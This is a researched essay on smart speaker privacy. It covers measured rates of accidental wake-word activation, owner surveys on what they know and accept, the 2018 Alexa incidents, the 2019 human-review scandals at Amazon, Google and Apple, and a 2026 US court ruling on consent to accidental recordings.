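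The main test used thirteen 24-hour samples of American English. Five came from television series such as *Game of Thrones* and *The Simpsons*, four from news programmes, and four from speech recordings that researchers use to train and test speech recognition. The team played each sample twice. Whenever a light came on, they replayed the ten seconds around it ten more times to check that the activation was real. Two reviewers then threw out every case in which someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

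| Wake word | Accidental activations in 13 days | Per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" (Microsoft) | 198 | 0.63 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 0.32 |
| "Computer" (Amazon) | 80 | 0.26 |
| "Amazon" | 67 | 0.21 |
| "Echo" (Amazon) | 43 | 0.14 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 0.07 |
| "Hey Siri" (Apple HomePod) | 9 | 0.03 |

The paper's running text gives slightly lower totals, such as 99 for "Alexa", because it leaves out one of the thirteen samples. The other four speakers had Chinese or German wake words and rarely reacted to English.

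Cloud verification changes the ranking. Schönherr and colleagues could not see the servers' decisions for every brand, so they assumed that the servers had accepted a mistake if the speaker's light stayed on for more than two seconds. By this measure the servers accepted about half of the accidental activations, with some variation between wake words, but Microsoft's servers accepted only 8 of about 200. Cortana's local detector was the least discriminating, but few of its mistakes became long recordings. If the servers accepted half of the mistakes for "Alexa", an Alexa speaker would have made about 50 long recordings, compared with Cortana's 8.

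Cortana sent a little audio to Microsoft even when it rejected an activation. Whether Alexa or Cortana did worse therefore depends on whether a person objects more to many tiny uploads or to a few long ones.

Many of the mistakes were near-rhymes, such as "OK, cool" for "OK Google", "a city" for "Hey Siri" and "Montana" for "Cortana". On the project's web page, Schönherr and colleagues show that "a letter", in an episode of *Game of Thrones*, triggered both the local model for "Alexa" and the one on the servers, while "We like some privacy" triggered only the local one. A car horn in *The Simpsons* also triggered "Alexa", but such cases were rare, and six hours of recorded noise without speech triggered nothing.

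Schönherr and colleagues also tried to predict which words would cause mistakes. They broke words into phones, the smallest units of speech sound, and measured how far each word was from a wake word:

L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of phones substituted, deleted and inserted to turn one word into the other, N is the total number of phones, and s, d and i are weights. The team played 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices and looked for the weights that best matched the mistakes. They settled on 1.46 for a substitution, 1.30 for a deletion and 0.24 for an insertion. Replacing or dropping a sound therefore makes a word much less likely to be mistaken for the wake word than adding one does.

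A refined version of the measure, which also considered which speech sounds changed, worked fairly well. Of the 100 words it placed closest to "Computer", 32 set off the speaker. But the 50,000 words had produced 826 triggers in all, and similar sounds could plausibly explain only 255 of them, so the team tuned the measure on just those. Users who avoid words that sound like "Alexa" would therefore still get accidental activations.

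A wake word can also work well in one language and badly in another. "Computer" activated by accident nine times during *Modern Family* in English, but only once during the same episodes dubbed into German. In Chinese, *dàgē* ("big brother") often set off "Echo". The team found no difference between male and female voices. They recommended that companies use two-word wake words, since adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort. But "Echo" caused fewer mistakes than the longer "Hey Cortana".

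### A million words of television

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Northeastern University in Boston and Imperial College London for *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020). They played 134 hours of Netflix programmes, including *The West Wing* and *Narcos*, to speakers with Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri and Cortana. The programmes contained just over a million words, and the team played them twice in each city. The London set had no Cortana speaker.

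They looked for accidental activations by filming the lights, checking the recording histories that Amazon and Google make available to customers, and logging traffic to the companies' servers with a router. Closed captions showed whether anyone on screen had said the wake word.

The highest rate, and the one people quote most, was 0.95 accidental activations an hour, from a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during the teenage drama *Riverdale*. Averaged over all twelve programmes, the same Echo Dot and the Cortana speaker each activated about 0.40 times an hour, and Apple's HomePod 0.38 times. Every programme set off at least one speaker.

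Most activations were short. Half of the HomePod's lasted less than about four seconds, but one in ten lasted ten seconds or more. The longest lasted 43 seconds and happened in only one run, so the team treated it as an outlier.

An earlier, more alarming figure still circulates. In February 2020, Fortune (2020) reported that smart speakers activate without permission between 1.5 and 19 times a day. That range came from the team's preliminary results, which they replaced in July after improving their analysis.

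Dubois and colleagues found no evidence that the speakers recorded constantly. This is reassuring for Amazon's and Google's devices, because the three methods agreed closely. The lights and the companies' histories matched in at least 96 per cent of cases, and bursts of traffic usually came when a light was on. The team found only four activations that were visible on camera but missing from the history, and in three of them there were signs that the speaker had sent audio.

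The evidence on the HomePod is weaker. Apple did not let customers see a history, and the HomePod's background traffic was sometimes heavier than its traffic during use. The team therefore could not reliably tell from the router when it was sending speech, and could rely only on its light. The stronger evidence against constant recording comes from the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues broke into, because they could read its encrypted traffic.

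The speakers responded inconsistently when Dubois and colleagues replayed the passages that had caused accidental activations. Most passages caused one in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Small differences in the sound reaching the microphone can move a borderline phrase across the detection threshold. An owner who tests a suspicious phrase by repeating it may therefore wrongly conclude that it cannot activate the speaker.

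Over the ten replays, the Echo Dots also became less likely to respond to passages that had set them off before. The team suspected, but could not confirm, that Amazon was adapting its detector to the voices or speech it had processed. If so, a speaker might make fewer mistakes the longer a household owned it, but Amazon might have to keep a profile of the household's voices.

The word "computer" appeared 60 times in the captions, but the speakers that had it as their wake word activated on only 12 of those occasions. Dubois and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Amazon tries to ignore the word when nobody is addressing the device. Alternatively, the detector may have missed it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the speaker stays inactive in both cases.

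### How often this would happen at home

At the HomePod's rate of 0.38 accidental activations an hour, a household where people talk or a television plays near the speaker for four hours a day would have an average of about 1.5 a day (4 × 0.38). If they happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a day without any is e^(−1.52), or about 22 per cent. A typical week would have about eleven accidental activations and one or two days without any.

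The estimate is probably too high even for television. The 0.38 is based on every distinct activation from either of two playings, but a household hears most conversations only once. If no passage had set off the speaker both times, the rate for a single playing would be half as high. Accidental activations also cluster, because some programmes and some voices cause more of them, so days without any are more common than the formula implies.

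| Assumed rate per hour | Expected per day, with four hours of speech | Days without any |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (Dubois and colleagues, two playings combined) | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.19 (the same data, lowest possible rate for one playing) | 0.8 | 47% |
| 0.03 (Schönherr and colleagues) | 0.1 | 89% |

The last row is for the same model of speaker, the HomePod, in the other experiment. It implies an accidental activation about once every nine days, compared with more than once a day in the first row. Both teams counted carefully, so the roughly thirteenfold difference needs an explanation.

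Different counting rules may explain some of the gap. Schönherr and colleagues replayed every candidate ten times to confirm it, and Apple's activations were among the hardest to reproduce. Dubois and colleagues counted every activation their camera recorded, after ruling out the wake word and any fault. The studies also used different programmes, rooms and volumes, and Apple may have updated the software in between. The size of the gap is a good reason not to quote any single figure as the HomePod's rate of accidental activation.

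I expect a talkative household to have anywhere from a few accidental activations a month to one or two a day, depending on the device and what is playing.

### What television audio cannot show

Actors speak clearly and take turns, usually near a microphone, while families interrupt each other, talk with their mouths full and shout from the next room. Dubois and colleagues found that unclear speech caused more mistakes. *Narcos* had the most mistakes per word, and many of its activations came from Spanish dialogue or indistinct English. They suggest that people who have an accent or sit far from the speaker may be at greater risk, but they could not test this because their recordings did not vary accent or distance separately.

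Homes are often quieter than television, though. One of Schönherr and colleagues' samples was made up of real four-person dinner parties, recorded in the hosts' homes. These recordings were the closest to ordinary domestic talk in either study, and they set off "Alexa" and "Hey Siri" only once each in 24 hours. The team attributed the low numbers to fewer words being spoken per hour. Even so, the same recordings set off "Amazon" ten times and Google's speaker seven times, more than most of the other samples did. It could therefore be a mistake to choose a wake word based on how it performs with television.

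An earlier trial by members of the Northeastern team, which Consumer Reports covered, also showed how much the rate of accidental activations depends on the audio. Four Echos, each with a different wake word, activated by accident 63 times during 21 hours of audiobooks, or about 0.75 times an hour per speaker. Audiobooks are almost continuous speech, so an hour of one gives a detector far more chances to make a mistake than an hour in most living rooms.

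Neither experiment directly tested the devices in private life. The programmes included no owner called Alex, no toddler learning to say "Echo" and no regular visitor whose voice confuses the detector. The devices were new or freshly reset, and the teams observed them over months rather than years. However, many people keep a smart speaker in the same room as their television, and for those households the test conditions were close to real ones.

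The companies are better placed than outsiders to measure accidental activations in people's homes. Apple said in 2017 that it made weekly estimates from a sample of real use, but it did not publish them. Staff who review such samples may hear speech nobody meant to share, and this became a scandal in 2019.

### Since 2020

No published measurements from 2025 or 2026 appear to repeat either experiment on current speakers. The hourly rates above are therefore about six years old, and there is no simple way to adjust them. Apple has since added checks against accidental activations, including a program that recognises when people are talking about Siri rather than to it. But with iOS 17 it also shortened the wake word from "Hey Siri" to "Siri" on most devices, which goes against the advice to use two words and makes detection harder.

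Accidental activations still happen, and in September 2026 Saraswat and colleagues called them "a persistent challenge". Their Samsung data include 1,309 accidental interactions, but they don't report how many hours of use these came from, so an hourly rate can't be calculated. Their opening example is a television that sets off an assistant with the same phrase day after day, because the system doesn't learn from the user saying "stop".

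The most detailed recent figures come from a device that has no wake word. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (*Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, 2026) studied a health assistant on smartwatches worn mostly by people aged 60 to 90 in German-speaking countries. Wearers touch the screen to speak to it, and it also turns on the microphone itself after a reminder, such as one to drink water. Over six months, the assistant failed to understand about 6 to 7 per cent of requests. The researchers sorted 3,030 different examples of these failures and found that 71 per cent came from unintended input, such as background conversation, a radio or remarks to someone else.

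That share applies only to what the assistant failed to understand, so it can't be compared with the figures for smart speakers. It shows, though, that a touch screen can also open a microphone at the wrong moment. The unintended inputs averaged 48 characters, compared with 31 for clear requests, because they often contained fragments of other people's conversations.

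## Voice assistants enter the home, 2014 to 2019

By 2017, 35.6 million Americans were using smart speakers, according to an industry estimate. The owners had chosen to keep a live microphone at home, and researchers began asking them what they thought it did, whether it worried them and why they had bought the speaker anyway.

### What owners knew

Manikonda, Deotale and Kambhampati (2017), in *What's up with Privacy?*, surveyed 51 students who used, or had used, an Echo or a Google Home, and asked them to rate their concern about privacy from 1 to 5. Ten (19.6 per cent) did not know that the device listens all the time. When the researchers told them and asked for the rating again, half gave a higher one, and some went from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 5.

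The survey's percentages come from only 51 students. Ten had not known, and about five of those ten gave a higher rating. Forty-five of the 51 were men, 49 were between 18 and 20, and all were studying science or engineering, so the survey can't give a rate for owners in general. But these students probably knew more about the technology than most buyers, so the share of all owners who didn't know was probably at least as large.

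Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub studied 17 smart speaker owners and 17 non-owners around the University of Michigan in the summer of 2017 (*Alexa, Are You Listening?*, 2018). The owners kept a diary for a week, noting when they used the speaker, when they thought of using it but didn't, and when it activated by accident. The researchers then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed the non-owners, who had considered buying a speaker and decided against it for reasons other than price.

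Fifteen of the owners had put a speaker in the busiest part of the home, and owners generally chose spots where it would best pick up their voices. None mentioned privacy when explaining where they had put it. Six had experienced accidental activations, which they found funny. Fifteen knew that the company kept a history of their requests, but most of those who looked at it did so for amusement. One parent treated the children's recordings like baby pictures, and another owner checked what the house-sitters had been asking.

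Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, asked 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers about their own recordings. Each participant installed a browser extension that fetched the history stored in their account, chose up to five recordings at random and played them back with questions about each. The researchers never had access to the audio. They ran the study in February 2019, when both companies kept recordings indefinitely unless the user deleted them.

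Only 48 per cent of the owners knew that the companies kept recordings indefinitely. Another 41 per cent thought the companies kept them temporarily, 4 per cent thought they kept none, and the rest were unsure. 56 per cent did not know they could look at their history, and almost half of those who did know were unaware that they could delete anything from it.

| | Manikonda and colleagues | Lau and colleagues | Malkin and colleagues |
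|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 51 students | 17 owners | 116 owners |
| Knew about the stored history | Not reported | 15 of 17 | 44% |
| Had deleted recordings | Not reported | 1 of 17 | 8% |
| Muted the microphone | 47% | 2 of 17 | About 5% |

The figures for muting differ so widely partly because the researchers asked different questions. Manikonda and colleagues asked directly whether people muted the device, and some students muted it only because it responded when nobody wanted it to. Malkin and colleagues asked an open question about steps people had taken to protect their privacy. Lau and colleagues found two people who muted their speakers, and the one who did so more often was trying to stop a child from playing with it.

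Survey wording also affects how worried owners appear. In Malkin and colleagues' survey, 28 per cent said they had ever had a privacy concern about their speaker. The Pew Research Center, as cited in Carnegie Mellon University's *Smart speakers & privacy choices*, found that more than half of owners were somewhat or very concerned about the data their speakers collected. Many people who have never thought much about the issue will agree that it concerns them when a pollster raises it.

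Malkin and colleagues also used recordings from people's homes, which the laboratory tests of accidental activation lacked. Participants judged over 10 per cent of the recordings to be unintended, including noise and television. The median participant's history held 1,850 interactions and the median speaker was 14 months old, which suggests roughly 190 unintended recordings per household, or about three a week. The true number was probably higher, because the extension left out recordings that the assistant had already recognised as mistakes and did not download the heaviest users' full histories. The estimate of three a week is within the range that the television experiments suggested.

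### Why worried people bought one anyway

Researchers call the gap between people's stated privacy worries and their behavior the privacy paradox. One explanation is that owners misunderstand the risk. Many of the people Lau and colleagues interviewed were sure that the companies recorded only commands, reasoning that storing everything would take too much space and computing power. That may be a fair argument about recording millions of homes at once, but storage and computing limits don't protect a particular person whose speech a company wants or is required to collect. Others said they were too boring for anyone to spy on.

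Another explanation is that owners know the risks and accept them for the convenience. Eleven of the 17 owners said something like this. But only two had actively weighed the risks, and they were also the most resigned. One had tried for years to avoid Google's services, found it exhausting and then bought a Google phone. After that, getting the speaker was hardly a separate decision.

Resignation is a separate explanation, and it doesn't require people to think they have struck a good bargain. Resigned people believe that companies will get their data whatever they do, so refusing one device seems pointless. Another owner in Lau and colleagues' study said that "the battle of privacy and convenience has been won by convenience". Eight of the 17 non-owners had turned down speakers over privacy. One of them felt there was no choice about carrying a phone that might listen, but refused a speaker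 because it was avoidable.

Ekaterina Hertog and Elizabeth Fetterolf tested these explanations in interviews with 16 young adults who used Alexa. According to Wadham College's *"It's not her fault!" Trusting Alexa, Not Amazon* (2022), many participants were certain that Amazon listened through the speaker, which suggests they had not misunderstood the device. They showed little sign of having weighed its drawbacks against its benefits. Resignation was common, and all but one disapproved of Amazon's data collection but saw no alternative.

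A deliberate trade-off looks like the weakest of the three explanations, since half the owners in Malkin and colleagues' survey didn't know how long the company kept the recordings they had supposedly traded. For 74 per cent of the recordings, the owner accepted that the company might use them to improve the assistant. For 49 per cent, the owner objected to the company using them for its own promotional offers, and for 65 per cent, to their use for offers from other companies. People had agreed to send a question in order to get an answer, and many felt that any other use broke the agreement.

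Information should change the behaviour of people who misunderstand, but resigned people need to believe that a precaution would work. Almost a quarter of Malkin and colleagues' participants said they would take precautions because of what the survey taught them, and 78 per cent said they would probably turn on automatic deletion if the company offered it. These are only intentions, but they suggest owners were less indifferent than their behaviour implied.

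All these figures leave out people who had already decided against buying a smart speaker. *Privacy concerns rise significantly as 1 in 3 consumers cite it* (May 2020), from the trade site Voicebot, reported that a third of consumers gave privacy as a reason to avoid the devices, and that fewer people planned to buy one than in earlier surveys.

News also affected how much people worried. Manikonda and colleagues collected more than 37,000 online reviews of the Echo and Google Home. About 85 per cent of the Echo reviews gave four or five stars. Complaints about privacy became noticeable from December 2016, when the press reported that investigators in Arkansas wanted recordings from a murder suspect's Echo. One reviewer who returned an Echo in 2017 mentioned judges issuing subpoenas for its records.

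### Two incidents in 2018

In early March 2018, Echo owners began to report that Alexa was laughing at them. Some heard the laugh after an unrelated request, and others when nobody had spoken to the device. One owner, quoted in Language Log's *Alexa laughs*, wrote that the speaker had not made the chime it made when someone woke it by accident, and added, "She simply just laughed. It was really creepy." Fortune (2018) reported that another owner described a canned laugh, unlike Alexa's usual one, and found no sign in the app that the device had heard a command.

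Amazon said that Alexa had, in rare cases, mistakenly heard the phrase "Alexa, laugh". According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Says It Has Fixed Randomly Laughing Alexa Speakers* (2018), the company disabled that phrase the same day and replaced it with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which is longer and so less likely to be heard by mistake. Amazon also had Alexa say that it could laugh before doing so.

The explanation is plausible, because a short command gives the software little to check. It doesn't account for the missing chime or the missing record in the app, though owners startled by a laugh in a dark room may not have observed carefully. The laugh itself made the incident disturbing. If the same mistake had switched on a lamp, few people would have written about it. A laugh implies that somebody is amused, and when nothing has prompted it, the listener can't tell why.

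In May 2018, a woman in Portland, Oregon, told the television station KIRO that her family's Echo had recorded a conversation at home about hardwood floors and sent it to one of her husband's employees. The employee phoned to tell them to unplug their Alexa devices.

Amazon blamed a chain of mistakes, starting with a word in the conversation that sounded like "Alexa" and woke the speaker. Alexa then interpreted some of what followed as a request to send a message and asked aloud who should receive it. It matched the next bit of conversation to a name in the contact list, asked for confirmation, and interpreted something else as "right". The woman said she had heard no such questions.

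Amazon called this string of events unlikely. It was certainly rare, but multiplying the odds of four separate mistakes would make it seem rarer than it was, because the first mistake made the others more likely. Once the software has asked for a name, it tries to find one in whatever it hears next, and once it has asked for a yes, it will accept almost any agreeable murmur. Malkin and colleagues cite reports of whole conversations being sent to people's contacts as a reason to measure how often accidental recordings occur.

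### A phantom friend or a box

Owners were describing Alexa as a person well before it laughed. In an early study of Amazon reviews of the Echo, Purington and colleagues counted a reviewer as personifying the device if the review called it "Alexa" or used "she" or "her". Reviewers in shared households personified it more often, as did those who described sociable exchanges with it.

The result from shared households contradicts the theory that lonely people look for company in machines, but the measure may be at fault. Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, gave Echo Dots to seven people aged 65 to 83 who had never used a voice assistant. Over three weeks they interviewed the participants four times, phoned them daily with automated questions and collected logs of their commands. All seven called Alexa "she" at some point, but one did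 so when talking to a visitor because saying "Alexa" would have woken the device. Another used "she" when describing a machine that had started working again. The same people also said "it" while praising Alexa's jokes. People who live with others have more occasion to talk about the speaker, so they may pick up the pronoun "she" without seeing the device as more of a person.

Politeness is an equally unreliable sign. Five of the seven said "please" or "thank you" to Alexa, and one of them explained that her mother had raised her to say thank you.

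One participant called Alexa a "phantom friend" and sometimes, when it spoke, imagined the faces of relatives she missed. Another, who had been married for a long time and now lived alone, liked having something say goodnight to her. She had friends to say goodnight to in the lobby of her building, but nobody once she was in her pyjamas. Her account suggests that loneliness can depend on the time of day.

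The participants' views also changed in both directions. A woman who had felt odd about talking to a machine came to call it an invisible friend, while a man who had compared it to a companion later called it "a good object to have". Alexa seemed most like a person when it answered promptly and used the owner's name. It seemed like an object when it sat silent or asked questions without following up on the answers. The study is weak evidence of how common any of this is, because it had only seven participants, whom the researchers had trained and telephoned every day.

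In *Voice-Based Agents as Personified Things*, Etzrodt and Engesser report two online surveys in which 853 and 435 people assessed Alexa and Google Assistant. Some saw the assistants as mere things, but most saw them as things with some features of a person.

Children may find it harder to tell what such a device does with their words. Lau and colleagues cite work by McReynolds on toys that respond to speech, which found that children often did not know the toy recorded them and were scared when they learned that it did. That work concerned toys, not smart speakers, but five of the speaker owners in Lau and colleagues' study had children who used the speaker often, some of them too young to read. In Malkin and colleagues' survey, 13.5 per cent of the owners who wanted to delete a recording gave a child's voice as a reason. Several had not realised until then that the company had the recording.

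### Whether a friendlier assistant lowers people's guard

An assistant that seems like a person could make its owner more or less worried about privacy. People mind being overheard by a human more than by a program. Malkin and colleagues' participants objected to quality checks on 15 per cent of their recordings if a computer did the checking, and on 31 per cent if an employee did. If Alexa seemed like a person in the kitchen, owners should find it more intrusive than a microphone.

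In *She's not listening they are*, Hertog and Fetterolf (2023) found that their participants tended to use human terms when they praised Alexa and mechanical ones when they talked about privacy. Participants blamed Amazon for the listening and treated Alexa as its unwitting tool. One said that the household hated Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, but "we separate Alexa from Jeff Bezos". The paper describes this as one of three ways users manage their distrust, and it lets them be fond of Alexa without trusting the company that receives what it hears.

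This would explain why the two findings don't conflict. An owner can dislike the thought of an Amazon employee listening and still feel at ease with Alexa, because the owner doesn't think of Alexa as the one collecting anything. Conversely, one of Pradhan and colleagues' participants grew suspicious once Alexa stopped seeming like company. When its chat feature disappointed her, she concluded that the feature was there "mainly for the purpose of recording what I had to say".

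The larger surveys had similar results but can't establish causation. For *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, Seymour and Van Kleek (2021) surveyed 500 users, using measures designed for relationships between people. Users with more developed relationships with their assistant also tended to trust it more and see it as more human. But people who already trust a device may grow fond of it more easily. According to *Alexa, she's not human but* (2021), earlier research found that privacy concerns damage trust, while work on service robots found that seeming human increases it. A friendly voice might therefore raise an owner's trust without removing the reason for concern.

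Trust and privacy concern also don't cover creepiness, which the owners who heard the laugh complained of. Only two of Manikonda and colleagues' students (4 per cent) mentioned it when asked about privacy. *Creepy Assistant*, published by Rachel Phinnemore and colleagues in 2023, develops and validates a scale for how creepy people find a voice assistant. On such a scale, people rate a set of statements instead of answering a single yes-or-no question, so researchers can compare how creepy assistants seem without inferring it from worries about data.

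### Mute buttons, plugs and ultrasound

An owner who wants to be sure a conversation is private can press the speaker's mute button. Of the 17 owners in Lau and colleagues' study, 11 knew about the button but only two used it. Two others tried to mute the device by telling it to stop listening.

Knowing what the mute button did was not enough to make people trust it. Neither of the two people who used it was fully convinced that it switched off the microphone. Nine owners said their first instinct would be to unplug the speaker, and one reasoned that she understood electricity but not what the button did "behind the scenes". Muting also defeats the purpose of a hands-free device, since the user must walk over to the speaker to unmute it before speaking to it again.

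In *Blackout and Obfuscator*, Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues (2018) built two alternative ways to keep a smart speaker from hearing conversations. Blackout, called PowerCut in a later version of the paper, is a remote-controlled plug that cuts the speaker's electricity. Obfuscator leaves the power on and plays ultrasound at 27 kilohertz, too high for people to hear. Ordinary microphones distort it into noise loud enough to drown out a conversation. The speaker works again as soon as the owner turns Obfuscator off.

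The team first built Obfuscator as a small cage with a door that shut the speaker in. People who tried it disliked having to touch it and thought closing the door would show others that they worried about privacy. The final version was a glass candle holder filled with decorative sand, placed beside the speaker.

The researchers demonstrated both devices and the mute button in 24 homes near their university in Wisconsin. All participants found the mute button the least convenient. Blackout annoyed them because the speaker took so long to restart, and some asked whether Obfuscator would upset the dog. Participants trusted both devices more than the button, largely because Amazon and Google had not made them. Yet some said they would prefer protection built into the speaker, as long as they could trust it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this a contradiction, because the company building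 it in would be the one the owner suspects.

These were 90-minute visits in which the interviewer had already asked about privacy, so they show what people thought of the devices but not whether anyone would keep using them. Participants also objected to paying more for the protection than for the speaker, and a household with several speakers would need several Obfuscators.

Mute buttons and plugs do even less for bystanders, who would have to ask the owner to use them. Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021), in *Owning and Sharing*, interviewed ten people who lived with a smart speaker and nine visitors to such homes, and found that both groups relied on informal manners, a "smart speaker etiquette". Owners may be more willing to act for others than for themselves. Malkin and colleagues found that their participants generally thought their own recordings were too dull to matter, but were more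 protective of recordings of children and guests. They suggest that researchers try asking people to choose privacy settings on someone else's behalf.

### Answers from 2025

*Exploring Smart Speaker Privacy Misconceptions and Knowledge Gaps* (Scheuneman, 2025), a student thesis at the University of Twente, surveyed 155 people, including smart speaker owners, other members of their households, visitors and non-users. Mistaken beliefs about privacy were equally common in all four groups. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier ones. Six or more years of news coverage and new privacy settings had apparently not left owners better informed than people who had never lived with a speaker.

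Lau and colleagues found that owners and non-owners of smart speakers were similarly unsure whether the devices were always recording, and differed mainly in whether they trusted the company. This weakens the idea that people buy speakers because they misunderstand them. If misunderstanding were the main reason, non-owners should be better informed.

Frequent use is a poor measure of that trust, because the resigned owners of 2017 used their speakers every day. After the first few weeks, they tended to use them for fewer things, mainly music and alarms. Amazon now reports rising use of the rebuilt Alexa, which could change how much owners stand to lose from being recorded. In 2019, many owners were unconcerned because their recordings held only song titles and questions about the weather, and one said that anyone listening would "get bored to death". That reason is weaker when an assistant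 holds long conversations and remembers what it hears.

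## Staff heard the recordings, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 reporters found people whose job was to listen to recordings from voice assistants. These workers said the job was usually boring, but they also heard things people would not want a stranger to hear, some of them from people who had not been talking to an assistant. The first lawsuits followed within weeks, and courts and prosecutors are still dealing with some of the cases.

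### What the reviewers heard

Bloomberg's *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* (10 April 2019) relied on workers who had signed non-disclosure agreements. Reviewers in Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania worked nine-hour shifts and listened to as many as 1,000 clips each. They heard a woman singing off key in the shower and a child screaming for help. Two of them heard what they believed was a sexual assault, according to Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* Two employees in Romania asked what to do about such recordings and said they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere. Futurism adds that reviewers sometimes shared clips in internal chat rooms for amusement or to relieve stress after hearing something disturbing.

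Amazon replied that it reviewed an extremely small sample of recordings and that reviewers had no direct access to information identifying the customer. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that some reviewers could see a user's geographic coordinates and find the home address by typing them into mapping software, as Price (2019) noted in an update to *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa*. Amazon's statement may have been literally true, since coordinates are not an address, but it gave customers a poor idea of what reviewers could find out.

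In July the Belgian public broadcaster VRT obtained the audio itself. For *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, VRT NWS reporters listened to more than a thousand clips from Google Home speakers and the Google Assistant phone app, with help from a man who worked for a Google subcontractor. In 153 of the clips, nobody had said "OK Google". Those clips included bedroom conversations, arguments, parents talking to their children and business calls. One source had to transcribe a recording of a woman in distress and knew of no clear guidelines for such cases. The only specific instructions concerned account numbers and passwords.

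Google had replaced users' names with serial numbers. But reviewers had to spell every name and address in the recordings correctly, so they looked them up on Google or Facebook and often discovered who was speaking. The reporters also identified people from the audio. They found a couple in the town of Waasmunster who immediately recognised the voices of their son and grandchild.

Later that month the Guardian published the account of an anonymous Apple subcontractor who checked whether Siri had activated by mistake. According to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*, the contractor said that accidental activations routinely captured sensitive speech, and that the sound of a zipper often triggered one. The recordings came with location and contact details.

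The evidence for the three accounts varies in strength. VRT had the recordings and checked them by finding the speakers. Bloomberg's sources were several workers, and Amazon confirmed that the programme existed. The Guardian relied on one unnamed person, though Thomas Le Bonniec, a former employee of a subcontractor in Ireland, has since described similar work on Siri under his own name.

Google told VRT that its language experts checked only about 0.2 per cent of audio clips, but even that share could reach most households. In the 2019 survey by Malkin and colleagues, the median participant's history held 1,850 interactions. A random 0.2 per cent sample would include 3.7 of them on average (1,850 × 0.002), and the chance that it included none would be about 2.5 per cent (0.998^1,850). Google's selection wasn't random, because the system passed on commands it had trouble with, so reviewers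 probably heard many clips from some homes and none from others.

### Why the companies did it and what users knew

Speech recognition software improves by training on recordings that people have accurately transcribed. Richard Ford, a scientist at the security firm Forcepoint, said in *The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I* (Newcomb, 2019) that the best training data came from real use, with barking dogs and people changing their minds. The companies also needed to check their detectors for mistakes. Apple's contractors had to listen to recordings to tell whether Siri had activated by mistake, so the work meant to reduce accidental recordings also led to contractors hearing them.

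This explains why the companies wanted real recordings, but not why they used recordings from people who had no idea that anyone would listen. Ford pointed out that a company could pay volunteers, though he doubted that this would be enough to get realistic data. Apple later required users' consent for human review and still kept developing Siri.

Google's terms told users that it stored their requests but did not mention that employees could listen to them. Google's Dutch office had made a video in which staff assured viewers, "No, you are not being eavesdropped". Amazon's marketing and privacy policy did not directly acknowledge that workers listened to recordings either, according to TidBITS's *Amazon Workers May Be Listening to Your Alexa Conversations*. Apple had never explicitly told users that people might review their Siri requests.

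Apple halted its programme within a week of the Guardian's report. In late August it apologised, promised to review only the recordings of users who opted in, and stopped keeping audio by default. ITPro's *Google defends eavesdropping on smart speaker recordings* reported that Google defended the work as crucial and said it would look for whoever had leaked the recordings. In September Google said that reviewers would hear no more audio from existing users unless those users confirmed that they wanted to take part. Amazon added a setting in August that let customers keep their recordings out of human review. Customers were still included unless they changed the setting, and most probably didn't, since Malkin and colleagues had found that few owners used the privacy controls they already had.

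### Whose consent counts

Whether recording a conversation is legal in the United States depends on who has agreed to it. Under the federal wiretap act's rule of one-party consent, a person may record a conversation they take part in, or one in which a participant has agreed beforehand, unless the purpose is a crime or another legal wrong. California, Washington, Florida, Maryland and several other states require all-party consent, so everyone in a private conversation must agree. Section 632 of the California Penal Code, part of the state's Invasion of Privacy Act, forbids intentionally recording a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties. A victim can sue for at least $5,000 per violation without proving any loss.

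A deliberate request to an assistant raises little difficulty under either rule, because the user is talking to the company's machine, which makes the company a party to the conversation under federal law. After an accidental activation, the company has recorded a conversation between two other people.

Judge Robert Lasnik examined this situation in a lawsuit against Amazon in Seattle. His ruling of 31 March 2026, *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2026), covers both people who had registered an Alexa device and people who lived with one that someone else had registered.

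Amazon's terms of use are written to cover "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". Lasnik held that this clause did not bind the unregistered plaintiffs in their wiretap claims. People do not accept a buyer's contract by using the appliance, and these plaintiffs relied on privacy statutes that apply regardless of the contract.

Amazon also argued that two of them had in effect registered through their spouses. Michael McNealy and his wife had bought their first Alexa device together, he had let her use his name for anything to do with electronics, and he had asked her to set up some functions for him. Lasnik found that she had acted as his agent, so her agreement bound him. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had bought and set up their device himself. Amazon relied on her remark that she was not technical and left such things to him, but that was not enough to show that she had authorised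 him to accept terms for her.

The remaining question was whether Tesoriero had consented by keeping and using the device. She had created a voice profile and chosen how Alexa addressed her. Lasnik thought this proved she knew Alexa responded to its wake word, but not that she knew it might record her conversations with her husband. She did know by the time she sued Amazon in 2021, and she kept the device, so Lasnik ruled that she had consented to any accidental recordings from then on.

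Under this part of the ruling, the more a person knows about accidental activations, the easier it is for a company to argue that they accepted the risk by staying in the room. News reports that warn about smart speakers may therefore weaken their readers' legal position. A resident who objects has to get the device removed, but may not have the power to do so.

The ruling concerned people who lived with the device, but its reasoning should apply at least as strongly to a dinner guest, who is even less involved in registering it and less likely to know about accidental recordings.

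Federal law may give such a guest less protection. If the host registered the speaker and accepted terms that disclosed accidental recordings, the host might count as the one participant whose prior consent federal law requires. Under an all-party rule, the host's consent would not be enough. Lasnik did not decide this point or list it among Amazon's arguments on the federal claim.

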